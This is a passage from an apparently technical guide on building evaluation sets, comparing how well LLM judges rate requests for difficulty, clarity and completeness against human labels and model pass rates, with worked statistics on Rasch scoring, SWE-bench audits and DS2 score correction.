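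The number of wins depends on the opponents. A medium question that happens to meet five easy ones gets five wins, the same as the hardest question in the log. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each question a difficulty d and estimating all the difficulties together:

P(judge picks A as harder) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_A − d_B)))

This has the same form as the Rasch model, except that each question is compared with another question instead of with a test-taker. Being judged harder than a difficult question therefore counts for more than being judged harder than an easy one.

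Results so far don't show that comparing questions by difficulty works clearly better than rating each one directly. In Xiong and colleagues' study of the PANCE medical exam, five comparisons per question did no better than direct ratings for Gemma 4 31B, and did worse for Gemma 3 27B. Comparisons remove the problem of inconsistent scales, but a model that can't predict what people find hard will get the comparisons wrong too.

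Li, Xu and colleagues used a small network to compare the difficulty of questions, rather than relying on a judge's opinion. They trained it on pairs of maths questions whose difficulty they had already estimated from the 35 models' answers, giving more weight to pairs that were further apart in difficulty. Training requires answers to thousands of questions, but the network can then compare new questions without anyone attempting them.

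### A model that confirms its own work

The network also provided the reward for training the rewriting model. After training, the network gave the rewrites an average probability of 80% of being harder than the originals, up from 75% for rewrites by the untrained model. These ratings are weak evidence on their own, because the rewriting model was trained to score well with the same network. Other models' results on the rewritten contest questions are better evidence, as their accuracy was on average 22% lower than on the originals.

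Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment without that last step on PiKa, their set of instructions meant to require expert knowledge. A model used the ten-point difficulty rubric to rewrite each instruction, aiming for a score of 1 or 2 without changing the topic. It then rewrote the rewritten instructions in the same way. GPT-4o rated all three versions using the rubric, and Yin and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 10,000 examples of each, with new responses for the rewritten instructions. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, after correcting for length.

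| Version | Rated difficulty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.39 | 31.0% |
| Rewritten once | 3.64 | 24.4% |
| Rewritten twice | 2.91 | 21.9% |

The difficulty column is circular because one model makes the instructions easier according to the rubric and another rates them using the same rubric. If the rubric counts technical vocabulary as difficulty, the first model will remove that vocabulary and the second will lower the score, even if people and models fail on the instructions as often as before. The ratings never reached the target of 1 or 2, so the check is somewhat informative, but it shows only that the two models apply the rubric similarly.

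A model may also disagree with the difficulty level it was told to write for. Tabib and Deedar had GPT-4o write 385 hard programming problems and then label their difficulty, and it labeled 384 of them medium. Nobody attempted the problems, so this inconsistency doesn't show how hard they really are.

The win rates are some outside evidence that the rewriting changed something useful, but they don't show that the change was in difficulty. Simpler instructions can also be answered with less, so the new responses probably contained less for the model to learn from. Two other results suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. A version of PiKa generated without expert personas was rated 3.11, slightly harder than the twice-rewritten one, but produced a win rate of only 13.8%. When a weaker model wrote the original data, the rated difficulty stayed at 7.39 but the win rate fell to 14.6%.

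Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this circularity in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They also have a model rewrite questions towards a target difficulty, but a group of reference models then attempts each rewrite, and the researchers calculate its difficulty from the results using the Rasch formula. The rewrites closest to the target serve as examples for the next round.

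After up to eight rounds, the selected questions missed their difficulty targets by an average of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.048 for a simpler search with the same budget. The true errors are probably larger, because Sun and colleagues picked the candidates whose estimates happened to fall closest to the target. Still, difficulty is measured from recorded failures, so the rewriting model can't produce it just by imitating a rubric.

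### How far exam results apply to users' requests

Exam questions are unusually hard for a judge to rank by difficulty, because exam writers have already removed the trivial, impossible and unclear ones, and those that remain are fairly similar in difficulty. User requests range from "hello" to research problems, so a judge that can't rank two medical questions may still have no trouble ranking user requests.

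A standard correction from psychological testing shows how much this could matter. If a rating has a correlation of r with difficulty across a whole log, and the spread of difficulty in an exam is a fraction u of the spread in the log, the correlation within the exam is:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose r is 0.8 and the exam has a third of the log's spread. Then r′ is about 0.41, close to GPT-4.1's average on the four exams. A judge with that result on an exam could therefore be much better at sorting a log, if its errors are about the same size throughout. The calculation doesn't show that any judge reaches 0.8 on a log.

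Some evidence from real requests supports coarse ratings. In the BenchBuilder study, GPT-4 beat a weaker model more often as a request's score rose. This result is closer to what a builder needs than a match with student performance, because a request can be useful for comparing models even if its rating poorly predicts how students would do. Coarse labels can also be useful despite errors that would ruin a fine ranking. The failure rate may differ greatly between the lowest-rated and highest-rated thirds of a log, even when the order within each third is close to random.

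In other ways, open-ended requests are harder to rate than exam questions. The judges on the four exams could see the answer keys, but open-ended requests have none. These requests also often leave out information that the task needs.

The exam results therefore cast the most doubt on fine distinctions between ratings. A builder can reasonably use ratings to discard greetings and simple factual questions, but needs evidence from people or models attempting the requests before treating a 7 as harder than a 6 or reporting that a set is "expert level" because its average rating is high.

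### How difficulty labels age

Even a correct difficulty label can go out of date as models change. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether people and models can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that, at the test's launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

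The Rasch formula gives a rough estimate of this change. If we treat the scores as success rates on one typical task, a success rate of 1% puts a model's ability 4.6 units below the task's difficulty, and 79% puts it 1.3 units above. The best models therefore gained about 6 units in eight months, twice the distance between the test-takers with abilities 1 and 4. The label "nearly impossible for models" was accurate in March but badly wrong by November, while "solvable by people" remained accurate throughout.

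Measured difficulty goes out of date in the same way. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that answer it wrongly, and notes that the result depends on the group. A request that nine out of ten models fail has a difficulty of 0.9, but this falls to 0.1 if the builder replaces them with ten newer models and only one fails.

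Difficulty labels go out of date at different rates, so subtracting a constant from all of them won't update them. Suppose two requests are both rated 0.9 for difficulty, one about a long calculation and the other about the unwritten customs of a small profession. Once models can run code, the first might fall to 0.1 while the second falls only to 0.8. The two requests then belong in different parts of the set, even though both original labels were correct.

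Rating the log again with a newer judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5 rated exam questions as easier than GPT-4.1 did, although the questions were no easier for students, so lower ratings may come from the change of judge rather than a change in who can do the task. A label of "hard" may also stop being true as models improve. A builder can avoid some of this confusion by recording the date and the models with each label, as in "failed by 11 of these 12 models in March 2026", which stays true.

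## Whether clarity and completeness ratings match real ambiguity

Developers can check difficulty ratings against how often people or models fail, but a log of requests has no comparable record of which ones were unclear. A model judge can also overlook missing information or flag a request that its recipient would understand. Asked to rate "What's 5 pm in London time?", it may assume that the user is in New York, as it might when answering, and rate the request as complete. This error lets unusable requests into an evaluation set. The judge may also rate "Same report as last month, but for Leeds" as too vague, although the colleague who wrote last month's report would know what to do. Excluding it would lose a usable request.

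### False alarms and missed ambiguity

In the requirements study that Baltes and colleagues summarise, most of the flaws the model flagged were false alarms. Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, had Llama 2 assess ten requirements for a stopwatch app and 63 for a smart home by answering nine yes/no questions about each, including whether it was unambiguous and whether it was complete. At least four people with software backgrounds, who weren't necessarily experts in requirements, answered the same questions, and their majority view served as the reference. Agreement between the model and this reference, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for the stopwatch and 0.05 for the smart home.

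Llama 2 reported far more faults than the human raters did. It rated 18 of the 63 smart-home requirements unambiguous and 15 complete, while the raters judged 49 unambiguous and 53 complete. Across all nine questions, the model reported 342 faults, and the raters agreed with about 43, or 13%. Since the raters found a fault in about 10% of cases, they would have agreed with faults reported at random almost as often.

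For the stopwatch, Llama 2 agreed with the human majority about the completeness of eight of the ten requirements (kappa 0.38), but about the ambiguity of only five, the number expected by chance. Ten requirements are too few for a firm conclusion. Llama 2 objected to a requirement for a prominent "Start" button, which the people found clear. It accepted one for displaying the total time since the last reset, which the people found ambiguous, perhaps because it doesn't specify whether paused time counts.

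When the people then read the model's verdicts and explanations, they accepted many of them, and kappa for the stopwatch rose to 0.75. The model may have pointed out real faults, or its explanations may just have been persuasive. A builder should therefore collect human labels before showing anyone the judge's ratings.

Other judges miss ambiguity instead. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) had ten models label 1,000 short factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset as ambiguous or unambiguous. The dataset's human labels mark 575 of them as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The table shows how often four of the models chose the right label.

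| Judge | Ambiguous questions | Unambiguous questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% |

None of the ten models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62%, where guessing would average 50%. GPT-4.1 flagged about 65% of the questions as ambiguous and GPT-4 flagged about 11%, so a builder who removed every flagged question would end up with a very different set depending on the judge.

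The judges did respond when questions were made clearer. AmbigQA includes precise rewrites of its ambiguous questions, and GPT-4.1 labelled 48% of the rewrites unambiguous, compared with 25% of the originals. It still flagged more than half of the rewrites as ambiguous, though some of those flags may be right, since the annotators could have missed a possible meaning.

Extra context made some judges worse at spotting ambiguity. When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, the share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o recognised fell from 80% to 62%. A passage that contains one good answer may make the question seem to have only one.

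Su and Cardie also had the models answer the questions. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous ones, although it had labelled 75.5% of them ambiguous when asked to judge them. So a builder can't conclude that a request is clear just because a model answers it without comment.

Newer models have done better, but on an easier test. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet looked for ambiguities researchers had planted in business tasks. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of ambiguities found, were above 0.93 on imprecise definitions and inconsistent information but diverged on other types. Each task contained three ambiguities and the models had to name exactly three types, so the test doesn't measure how often they would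 flag a clear task.

### What human reviewers missed in SWE-bench

People also overlook gaps in instructions, even when they are paid to find them. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and its fix has to pass tests it can't see. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers checked 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers rated each description from 0 (well specified) to 3, and a 2 or 3 from any of them disqualified the task.

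In one task from the original set, a user noticed that a setting had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required a warning with exact wording, which the software's developers had settled in a discussion that the model had no access to.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the descriptions as underspecified. A description counted as flagged if any one of its three reviewers flagged it, so the average reviewer may have flagged as few as 13% of descriptions (if no two reviewers ever flagged the same one) or as many as 38% (if all three always agreed). OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions, unfair tests or other faults, and built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest.

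*SWE-rebench* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5-72B, after training on these human labels, predicted the clarity label with 79% accuracy on 413 other tasks. Always choosing the more common label would have been slightly more accurate, because 329 of those tasks (80%) had it. The model did learn something, because its F1, averaged over both labels in proportion to their frequency, was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for always choosing the more common label.

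Many faulty tasks survived the human review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on particular details of the implementation.
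- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the full set, since the audit covered only 138 of the 500 tasks. The research group Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%.

Some of these descriptions look fine but omit something the hidden tests require. One reports, with an example, that a mathematical function misses a root of an equation, but the developers' original fix solved three separate problems, and the hidden tests cover all of them. Another task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. Completeness depends on what the grader requires, so a judge that sees only the instruction will miss requirements that exist only in a hidden test or reference answer.

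Judges can find more of these faults when they have more information. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a later test with 731 public tasks. AI agents read the surrounding code, ran tests and examined models' failed attempts, which helped them distinguish missing information from details a programmer could look up. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken. Both figures include faulty tests as well as unclear descriptions. The engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so the comparison can't show what the filter missed.

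### Measuring what missing information costs

A builder can add the missing information to a request and see how much the answers improve, instead of judging whether the request looks incomplete. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) did this with 653 questions that people had posted with images on Korean websites. One user asked how to remove "this", meaning a metal fitting left on a ceiling. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state what the user had left out, and three people checked the rewrites against the images. Models then answered both versions, and GPT-5-Mini graded the answers against the same checklist.

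Completing the questions raised the scores of six models by 7.8 to 21.7 percentage points. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano rose from 21.2% to 43.0%. In a pilot with 100 English questions, four models gained 3.2 to 6.6 points.

Web search didn't fully make up for the missing details. GPT-5 with search scored 55.6% on the original questions, below the 57.6% it scored without search on the completed ones. A search engine can't find much when a question asks how to remove "this" without saying what "this" is.

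The gain measures incompleteness by its effect. The task and the checklist stay the same while the information in the request changes, so the difference in scores estimates what the omission cost:

gain = score on the completed request − score on the original

The gain also depends on who answers. Human reviewers had already removed questions they found unclear, and the rest had received answers on the websites, so the original questions were usable for readers who shared the context. A strong model can infer some details that a weaker one needs the user to state. A gain of zero is harder to interpret because it can mean that nothing was missing, that the model guessed the missing detail correctly, or that it would have failed even with that detail.

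The Korean gains probably overstate how much missing information hurts performance, because the rewrites also describe parts of the images. One rewrite names the game in a screenshot, *Genshin Impact*, which a model would otherwise have had to recognise. A log of text requests avoids this problem, but whoever completes a request has to guess what the user meant.

Memorised answers can hide the effect of missing information on a model's performance. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that was missing from the task description but included in later versions of the software. Completing that description would do little to improve the model's performance, even though the original lacked essential information.

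### Comparing the readings behind several answers

Another check is to leave the request unchanged and look for different interpretations in the answers. For example, the request might be "Our 3 pm call has moved forward an hour. Write a one-line message telling the team when it starts." Some people would take the new time to be 2 pm and others 4 pm, because "forward" can mean earlier or later.

To see whether both readings turn up, the builder has a model answer the request ten times at a temperature above 0, then sorts the answers by the time they give and ignores differences in wording. The model also answers a precise version of each reading. The results might be:

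| Version of the request | Answers giving 2 pm | Answers giving 4 pm |
|---|---|---|
| "moved forward an hour" | 8 | 2 |
| "moved an hour earlier" | 10 | 0 |
| "moved an hour later" | 0 | 10 |

If the model gives 2 pm 80% of the time, two answers to the original have a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 chance of reflecting different readings. The answers to the precise versions aren't split, which shows that the original's wording causes the disagreement. If they had been split too, the model might have been bad at working out the time.

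Agreement among the answers is weaker evidence of clarity than disagreement is of ambiguity. If the model takes "forward" to mean later only 5% of the time, all ten answers will give the earlier time, 2 pm, about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the request will look clear. Adding answers from other models makes the rarer reading more likely to appear. In longer answers, such as essays or programs, the reading may not be obvious, so the builder can have a judge list the assumptions behind each answer before sorting the answers.

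*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several checks of this kind on text and image questions. It reports AUROC, the chance that an ambiguous question gets a higher ambiguity score than a clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover average results for three groups of open models.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the question is ambiguous | 0.49–0.58 |
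| Compare several answers to the question | 0.53–0.59 |
| Also compare answers to slightly edited versions | 0.61–0.64 |

The edits are mechanical, such as replacing a word with a synonym or putting "Hey so" in front of the question. In one test, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.64 when a language model paraphrased the question instead. A paraphrase can remove the ambiguity by choosing one reading. For example, if the model changed "moved forward an hour" to "now starts an hour earlier", every answer would agree.

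Even the best method made many errors. With Gemma 3 27B on one set of image questions, it missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions, nearly all of which had an unclear reference, such as a word that could apply to several objects. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear questions as ambiguous. Of those, 22 were counting questions, where the answers probably varied because the model was uncertain of the number. All the models tested had 27 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might give different results.

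### Whether to remove unclear requests

Removing unclear requests makes some tests fairer. A model can't get a missing requirement clarified during SWE-bench, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the filtered version, SWE-bench Verified. The filtered version has a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

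Real users write unclear requests, and a test set without them can't measure how well a model handles them. BenchBuilder favours unambiguous requests, so a builder who wants unclear ones will probably have to collect them separately. Automatic filtering can also discard many clear requests. Removing every AmbigQA question that GPT-4.1 flagged as ambiguous would remove about half of the unambiguous ones.

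Whether to keep an ambiguous request should depend on whether the test allows a good response. Good responses include asking which way the call moved, writing a message for each reading, and writing one for 2 pm while mentioning the assumption. If the graders can give credit for these, the request is worth keeping. If they accept only "4 pm", the builder should reword the request or drop it.

A test of whether models notice unclear requests also has to include clear ones, because otherwise a model that asks about everything will score well. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's study, more than any other model. But it also asked on 5.4% of the unambiguous ones, so ambiguity wasn't the reason it asked.

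When a request for a one-line message is unclear, most users would probably prefer a draft with a stated assumption to a question they have to answer first. But if a user with two old servers tells a model to wipe "the old server", the model should ask which one. The marking guide for each unclear request therefore has to list the plausible readings and specify whether the model can get full credit by stating an assumption or has to ask.

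## Checking and correcting the ratings before using them

A judge's errors depend on the model, the rating prompt and the log, so a builder can't determine from published results how good a particular set of ratings is. The builder can check by labeling a sample of the instructions by hand and comparing those labels with the judge's, to see where the errors are and whether to correct the ratings or replace them.

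### Labelling a sample by hand

The size of the sample limits how precisely the builder can know the judge's accuracy. BenchBuilder's judge matched the reference labels, which came from other models, on 85.6% of 200 requests. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.856 × 0.144 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 90%. Halving the margin would take 800 labels.

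A random sample also spends most of its labels on requests far below the cut-off, where an error of one point changes nothing. It's better to divide the log by the judge's score and label more requests on either side of the cut-off. Suppose a builder keeps requests that score 6 or 7, and labels 200 from a log of 10,000:

| Judge's score | Requests in log | Labelled by hand | Deserve 6 or more | Estimate for the log |
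|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 6,500 | 50 | 1 | 130 |
| 5 | 1,700 | 75 | 18 | 408 |
| 6–7 | 1,800 | 75 | 45 | 1,080 |

About 60% of the requests the judge keeps are good, with a margin of error of 11 points. A random sample would include only about 36 of the requests it keeps, which would widen the margin to 16 points. The table also shows that the judge rejects about 540 good requests, most of which it scored 5.

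The builder has to weight each band by its size, because 32% of requests in the sample deserve a 6 or more, but only about 16% in the whole log do. The lowest band still needs some labels because it is so large. If one of 50 labeled requests from that band is good, the estimate for the whole band is 130 good requests, but the true number could be anywhere from a handful to nearly 700.

At least two people should label part of the sample independently. If they agree on only 80% of requests, the builder can't expect the judge to agree with either of them much more often.

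### Finding and correcting the errors

The right correction depends on the pattern of disagreements:

| Pattern in the sample | What to try |
|---|---|
| The judge scores everything about a point too low | Lower the cut-off by a point |
| Most errors involve one subject or language | Set a separate cut-off for it, or have people rate it |
| The judge misreads one criterion | Reword the criterion and rate the log again |
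| Repeated ratings of the same request differ widely | Average more repeats |
| Repeats agree, but the errors have no pattern | Change the judge, or measure what models do with the requests |

The builder should test the correction on labels that were not used to choose it. Someone who tries ten cut-offs on the same 200 labels and keeps the best one will overestimate how well it works.

Sometimes a builder only needs to know what share of a log qualifies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical screening to judges of responses, and it works the same way for instructions. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of qualifying requests it keeps) and its specificity (the share of other requests it rejects):

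true share = (share kept + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge keeps 27% of requests and both rates are 0.86, the true share is (0.27 + 0.86 − 1) / 0.72 ≈ 18%. With a large log and 100 hand-labelled requests of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 26%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. But the corrected share in that example is zero, and cutting the interval off at zero makes it narrower. If the same judge had kept half the items instead of 30%, the paper's formula would give an interval about 21 points wide.

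The correction fixes the total but doesn't show which requests the judge got wrong. It also fails if the error rates come from a different kind of request. For example, error rates measured on coding questions may be wrong for requests for advice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about responses, and warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification.

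### Repeating the ratings that vary most

When the problem is random variation, some instructions need more repeat ratings than others. A judge may give "hello" the same score every time but give a vague business request different scores. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) set the number of ratings for each item in proportion to the variance of its scores.

For example, suppose the scores of three requests have variances of 0.04, 0.16 and 1.00, and the builder can collect 30 ratings in total. Collecting ten for each request would give standard errors of 0.06, 0.13 and 0.32. Collecting 1, 4 and 25 instead would give a standard error of 0.20 for all three, which reduces the largest error by more than a third.

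In practice the builder doesn't know the variances beforehand, so the method starts by rating every item equally often, then repeatedly re-rates the item with the largest estimated variance relative to its number of ratings.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano each rated every pair 30 times on each of four attributes, and the researchers simulated longer runs by drawing from those ratings. They report that the method needs about half as many ratings as an even split to reach the same worst-case error. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the method's largest error was 0.27 points with 50,000 ratings, compared with 0.29 for an even split of 100,000.

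The saving was not always that large. In four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute, 50,000 targeted ratings had lower error than 100,000 evenly split ones. In the other four, the targeted ratings had 6% to 22% higher error.

The first phase alone used about 20 ratings per pair, which is more than most builders can collect for a whole log. A shorter phase of about 11 ratings per pair made the variance estimates less reliable, and in the example shown, the method did no better than an even split after 50,000 ratings.

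Someone choosing test questions can avoid more repeat ratings by considering the cut-off as well as how much the ratings vary. If the cut-off is an average of 6, a request that scores 1, 4 and 2 is unlikely to reach it with further repeats, even though its ratings vary a lot. Repeats are more useful for a request that scores 5, 6 and 6, because its average is close to the cut-off, even though its ratings vary less.

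### Using a panel of judges

Adding other judges can correct errors that rerunning one judge can't, provided the judges make different errors. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Jury-on-Demand, a method that selects a panel of judges separately for each item. They tested it on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, not on instructions.

The method needs human scores for training. For each of ten judges, a small statistical model learns to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human one, using features such as the text's length, complexity and topic. For a new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores accordingly. If judges with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give scores of 2, 4 and 4, the result is

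(0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 4) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 3.1

compared with a plain average of 3.3.

The table shows how well several methods matched human scores on whether answers stuck to their source documents. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two raters ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |
| All ten judges, with fixed weights learned by regression | 0.65 |
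| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |

The plain average did worse than the best judge alone, so adding weak judges can make a panel worse. Fixed weights achieved about 70% of Jury-on-Demand's gain over the plain average and are much simpler to set up. A builder with a few hundred human labels could reasonably start with fixed weights.

Neither method helps when all the judges make the same mistake. If all ten judges mistake technical vocabulary for difficulty, no set of positive weights will give a low score to an easy request full of jargon. Li, Wang and colleagues found that the panel failed more often on long and complex answers, where even the judges it selected had low predicted reliability. They also tried adjusting individual judges' scores to match human ones, which sometimes helped and sometimes made the bias worse.

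### Correcting scores without human labels

In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose DS2, a method that estimates a judge's error rates from its own scores. They applied it to about 300,000 training examples, each consisting of an instruction and its response. The judges rated the two together for rarity, complexity and informativeness, so the scores don't describe the instruction alone.

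Three judges gave each example an overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini spread its scores fairly widely, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a large share of the examples a 3.

DS2 describes a judge's errors with a score transition matrix. Each entry is the probability that the judge gives score j to an example whose true score is i:

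T(i, j) = P(judge gives j | true score is i)

A perfect judge would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With six scores the matrix has 36 entries, but the method is easier to follow with only two scores. Suppose that 40% of examples are truly good, and that the judge behaves like this:

| | Judge says good | Judge says poor |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truly poor | 0.2 | 0.8 |

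The builder can see the judge's scores but doesn't know any of these numbers. To estimate them, DS2 converts each example to an embedding and finds its two nearest neighbours. It assumes that all three examples have the same true score and that the judge's errors on them are independent.

Let p be the share of examples that are truly good, a the chance that the judge calls a good example good, and b the chance that it calls a poor one good. The builder can count how often the judge says "good" for one example, for two neighbours, and for all three:

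m₁ = pa + (1 − p)b = 0.48

m₂ = pa² + (1 − p)b² = 0.348

m₃ = pa³ + (1 − p)b³ = 0.2964

That gives three equations for three unknowns. The values of a and b are the two solutions of x² − sx + t = 0, where

s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 1.1

t = s × m₁ − m₂ = 0.18

The solutions are 0.9 and 0.2. If the judge is better than chance, a is the larger one. Then p = (0.48 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.4, so the method recovers all three numbers without any true labels. With six scores there are many more equations, and a computer finds the best fit.

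Bayes' rule then gives the share of examples with a particular score that the judge has misrated:

P(not truly good | rated good) = 1 − P(rated good | truly good) × P(truly good) / P(rated good)

= 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.48 = 0.25

Out of 10,000 examples, the judge rates 4,800 good, but about 1,200 of those are truly poor. The formula doesn't identify which ones, so DS2 ranks the 4,800 by how well their scores match their neighbours' scores. It treats the 1,200 that match worst as errors and may change each one's score to one based on its neighbours' scores.

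Correcting scores using those of neighbouring examples tends to pull rare high scores towards 3, because so many neighbours have a 3. DS2 limits the number of changes to reduce this effect, but the corrected data still had noticeably more 3s and fewer high scores, which matters to a builder who wants only the highest-rated instructions.

### Whether the corrected scores are better

Pang and colleagues tested DS2 by training models on 10,000 selected examples, or 3.3% of the data. They favoured examples with high corrected scores and, among those with equal scores, examples unlike their neighbours. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average over five benchmarks.

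| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| All 300,000 examples | 57.7 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 57.4 |
| 10,000 chosen with uncorrected scores | 59.2 to 60.7 |
| 10,000 chosen with corrected scores | 60.2 to 61.4 |

The ranges cover the three judges. Most of the gain came from selecting examples, and correcting the ratings added only 0.4 to 1.2 points. One of the five benchmarks used only 200 questions, so chance on that benchmark alone could move the average by about 0.7 points. With the older Llama-2-7B, the selected examples matched the full data when chosen using one judge's scores and did slightly worse when chosen using the other two judges' scores.

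Better training results also don't show that the corrected scores are closer to the true ones. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction and describes its scores as estimates rather than independently verified labels.

DS2's central assumption is that examples with similar embeddings have the same true quality. This fits some of the published neighbours well. GPT-4o-mini gave scores of 4, 3 and 1 to three requests to name three applications of AI, all with nearly identical answers, so the spread is almost certainly the judge's error. The assumption fits other published neighbours less well, such as a question about the colour of Mars and a request for a multiple-choice question whose answer is Mars, which are different tasks.

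The assumption is riskier for clarity, completeness and difficulty. A request for the number of compost bags needed to fill a raised bed is incomplete without the bed's depth, but adding the depth barely changes the wording. Similarly, proving that there are infinitely many primes is a standard exercise, but generations of mathematicians have failed to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two.

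Pang and colleagues accept that the assumption sometimes fails. They argue that a small difference that makes an answer wrong has less effect on their scores because the scores cover rarity and informativeness as well as correctness. They also argue that a few bad groups of neighbours do little harm because the equations use averages over all the groups. In earlier work on images, which they cite, the method still beat its rivals when 20% of items broke the assumption.

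The second reply is reasonable for occasional failures. The first is less helpful for rating completeness, since one missing fact can change the whole rating. The paper also reports that neighbours' scores were closer together after correction. For Llama, the share of groups with an average gap of at most one point rose from 58% to 79%. But DS2 changes scores to match their neighbours, so the gaps would probably shrink even if the assumption were false.

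Shared errors are a more serious problem. A judge that overrates a request because of its jargon may also overrate the two neighbours, which use the same jargon. If all errors are shared in this way, m₁, m₂ and m₃ are all 0.48, and the equations give a = 1 and b = 0, which would be DS2's estimate for a perfect judge. DS2 can therefore detect scattered errors but not a bias towards a whole type of request, so a builder still needs hand-labelled examples to check whether the corrected scores are better.

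### Measuring what happens when models try

The alternative is to have models attempt the instructions and use the results in place of a rating. The simplest measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In *Act Wisely* (2026), which selects image-based tasks for training, a model attempts each task eight times, and the researchers keep only tasks with both successes and failures. The chance of keeping a task with pass rate p is

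1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

With eight attempts per task, the filter has a 99% chance of keeping a task with a pass rate of 0.5, 57% for 0.9 and 15% for 0.98. It reliably keeps tasks of middling difficulty, but eight attempts are too few to distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. A task that no model passes may also have a faulty answer key, so a person should read it.

The pass rate also depends on which models attempt the task, and item response theory can account for their abilities. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, chosen from different parts of a public ranking. Each model attempted each question up to 32 times. Leaving models out one at a time suggested that 12 were enough for stable estimates.

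They argue that a plain failure rate is inadequate because it ignores which models failed. But under the Rasch model they use, if every model attempts every question equally often, ranking the questions by difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by failure rate. The Rasch model is most useful when different models have attempted different questions. It also lets a builder add a question later by holding the models' abilities fixed and estimating only the new question's difficulty.

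Measuring difficulty can also reveal gaps in the range of difficulties a set covers. Sun and colleagues found that on AIME24, a set of 30 contest maths problems, the five widest gaps between neighbouring difficulties covered half the range. If a model improved only on problems whose difficulty fell within one of those gaps, its score might barely change.

### Judging a prompt by its responses

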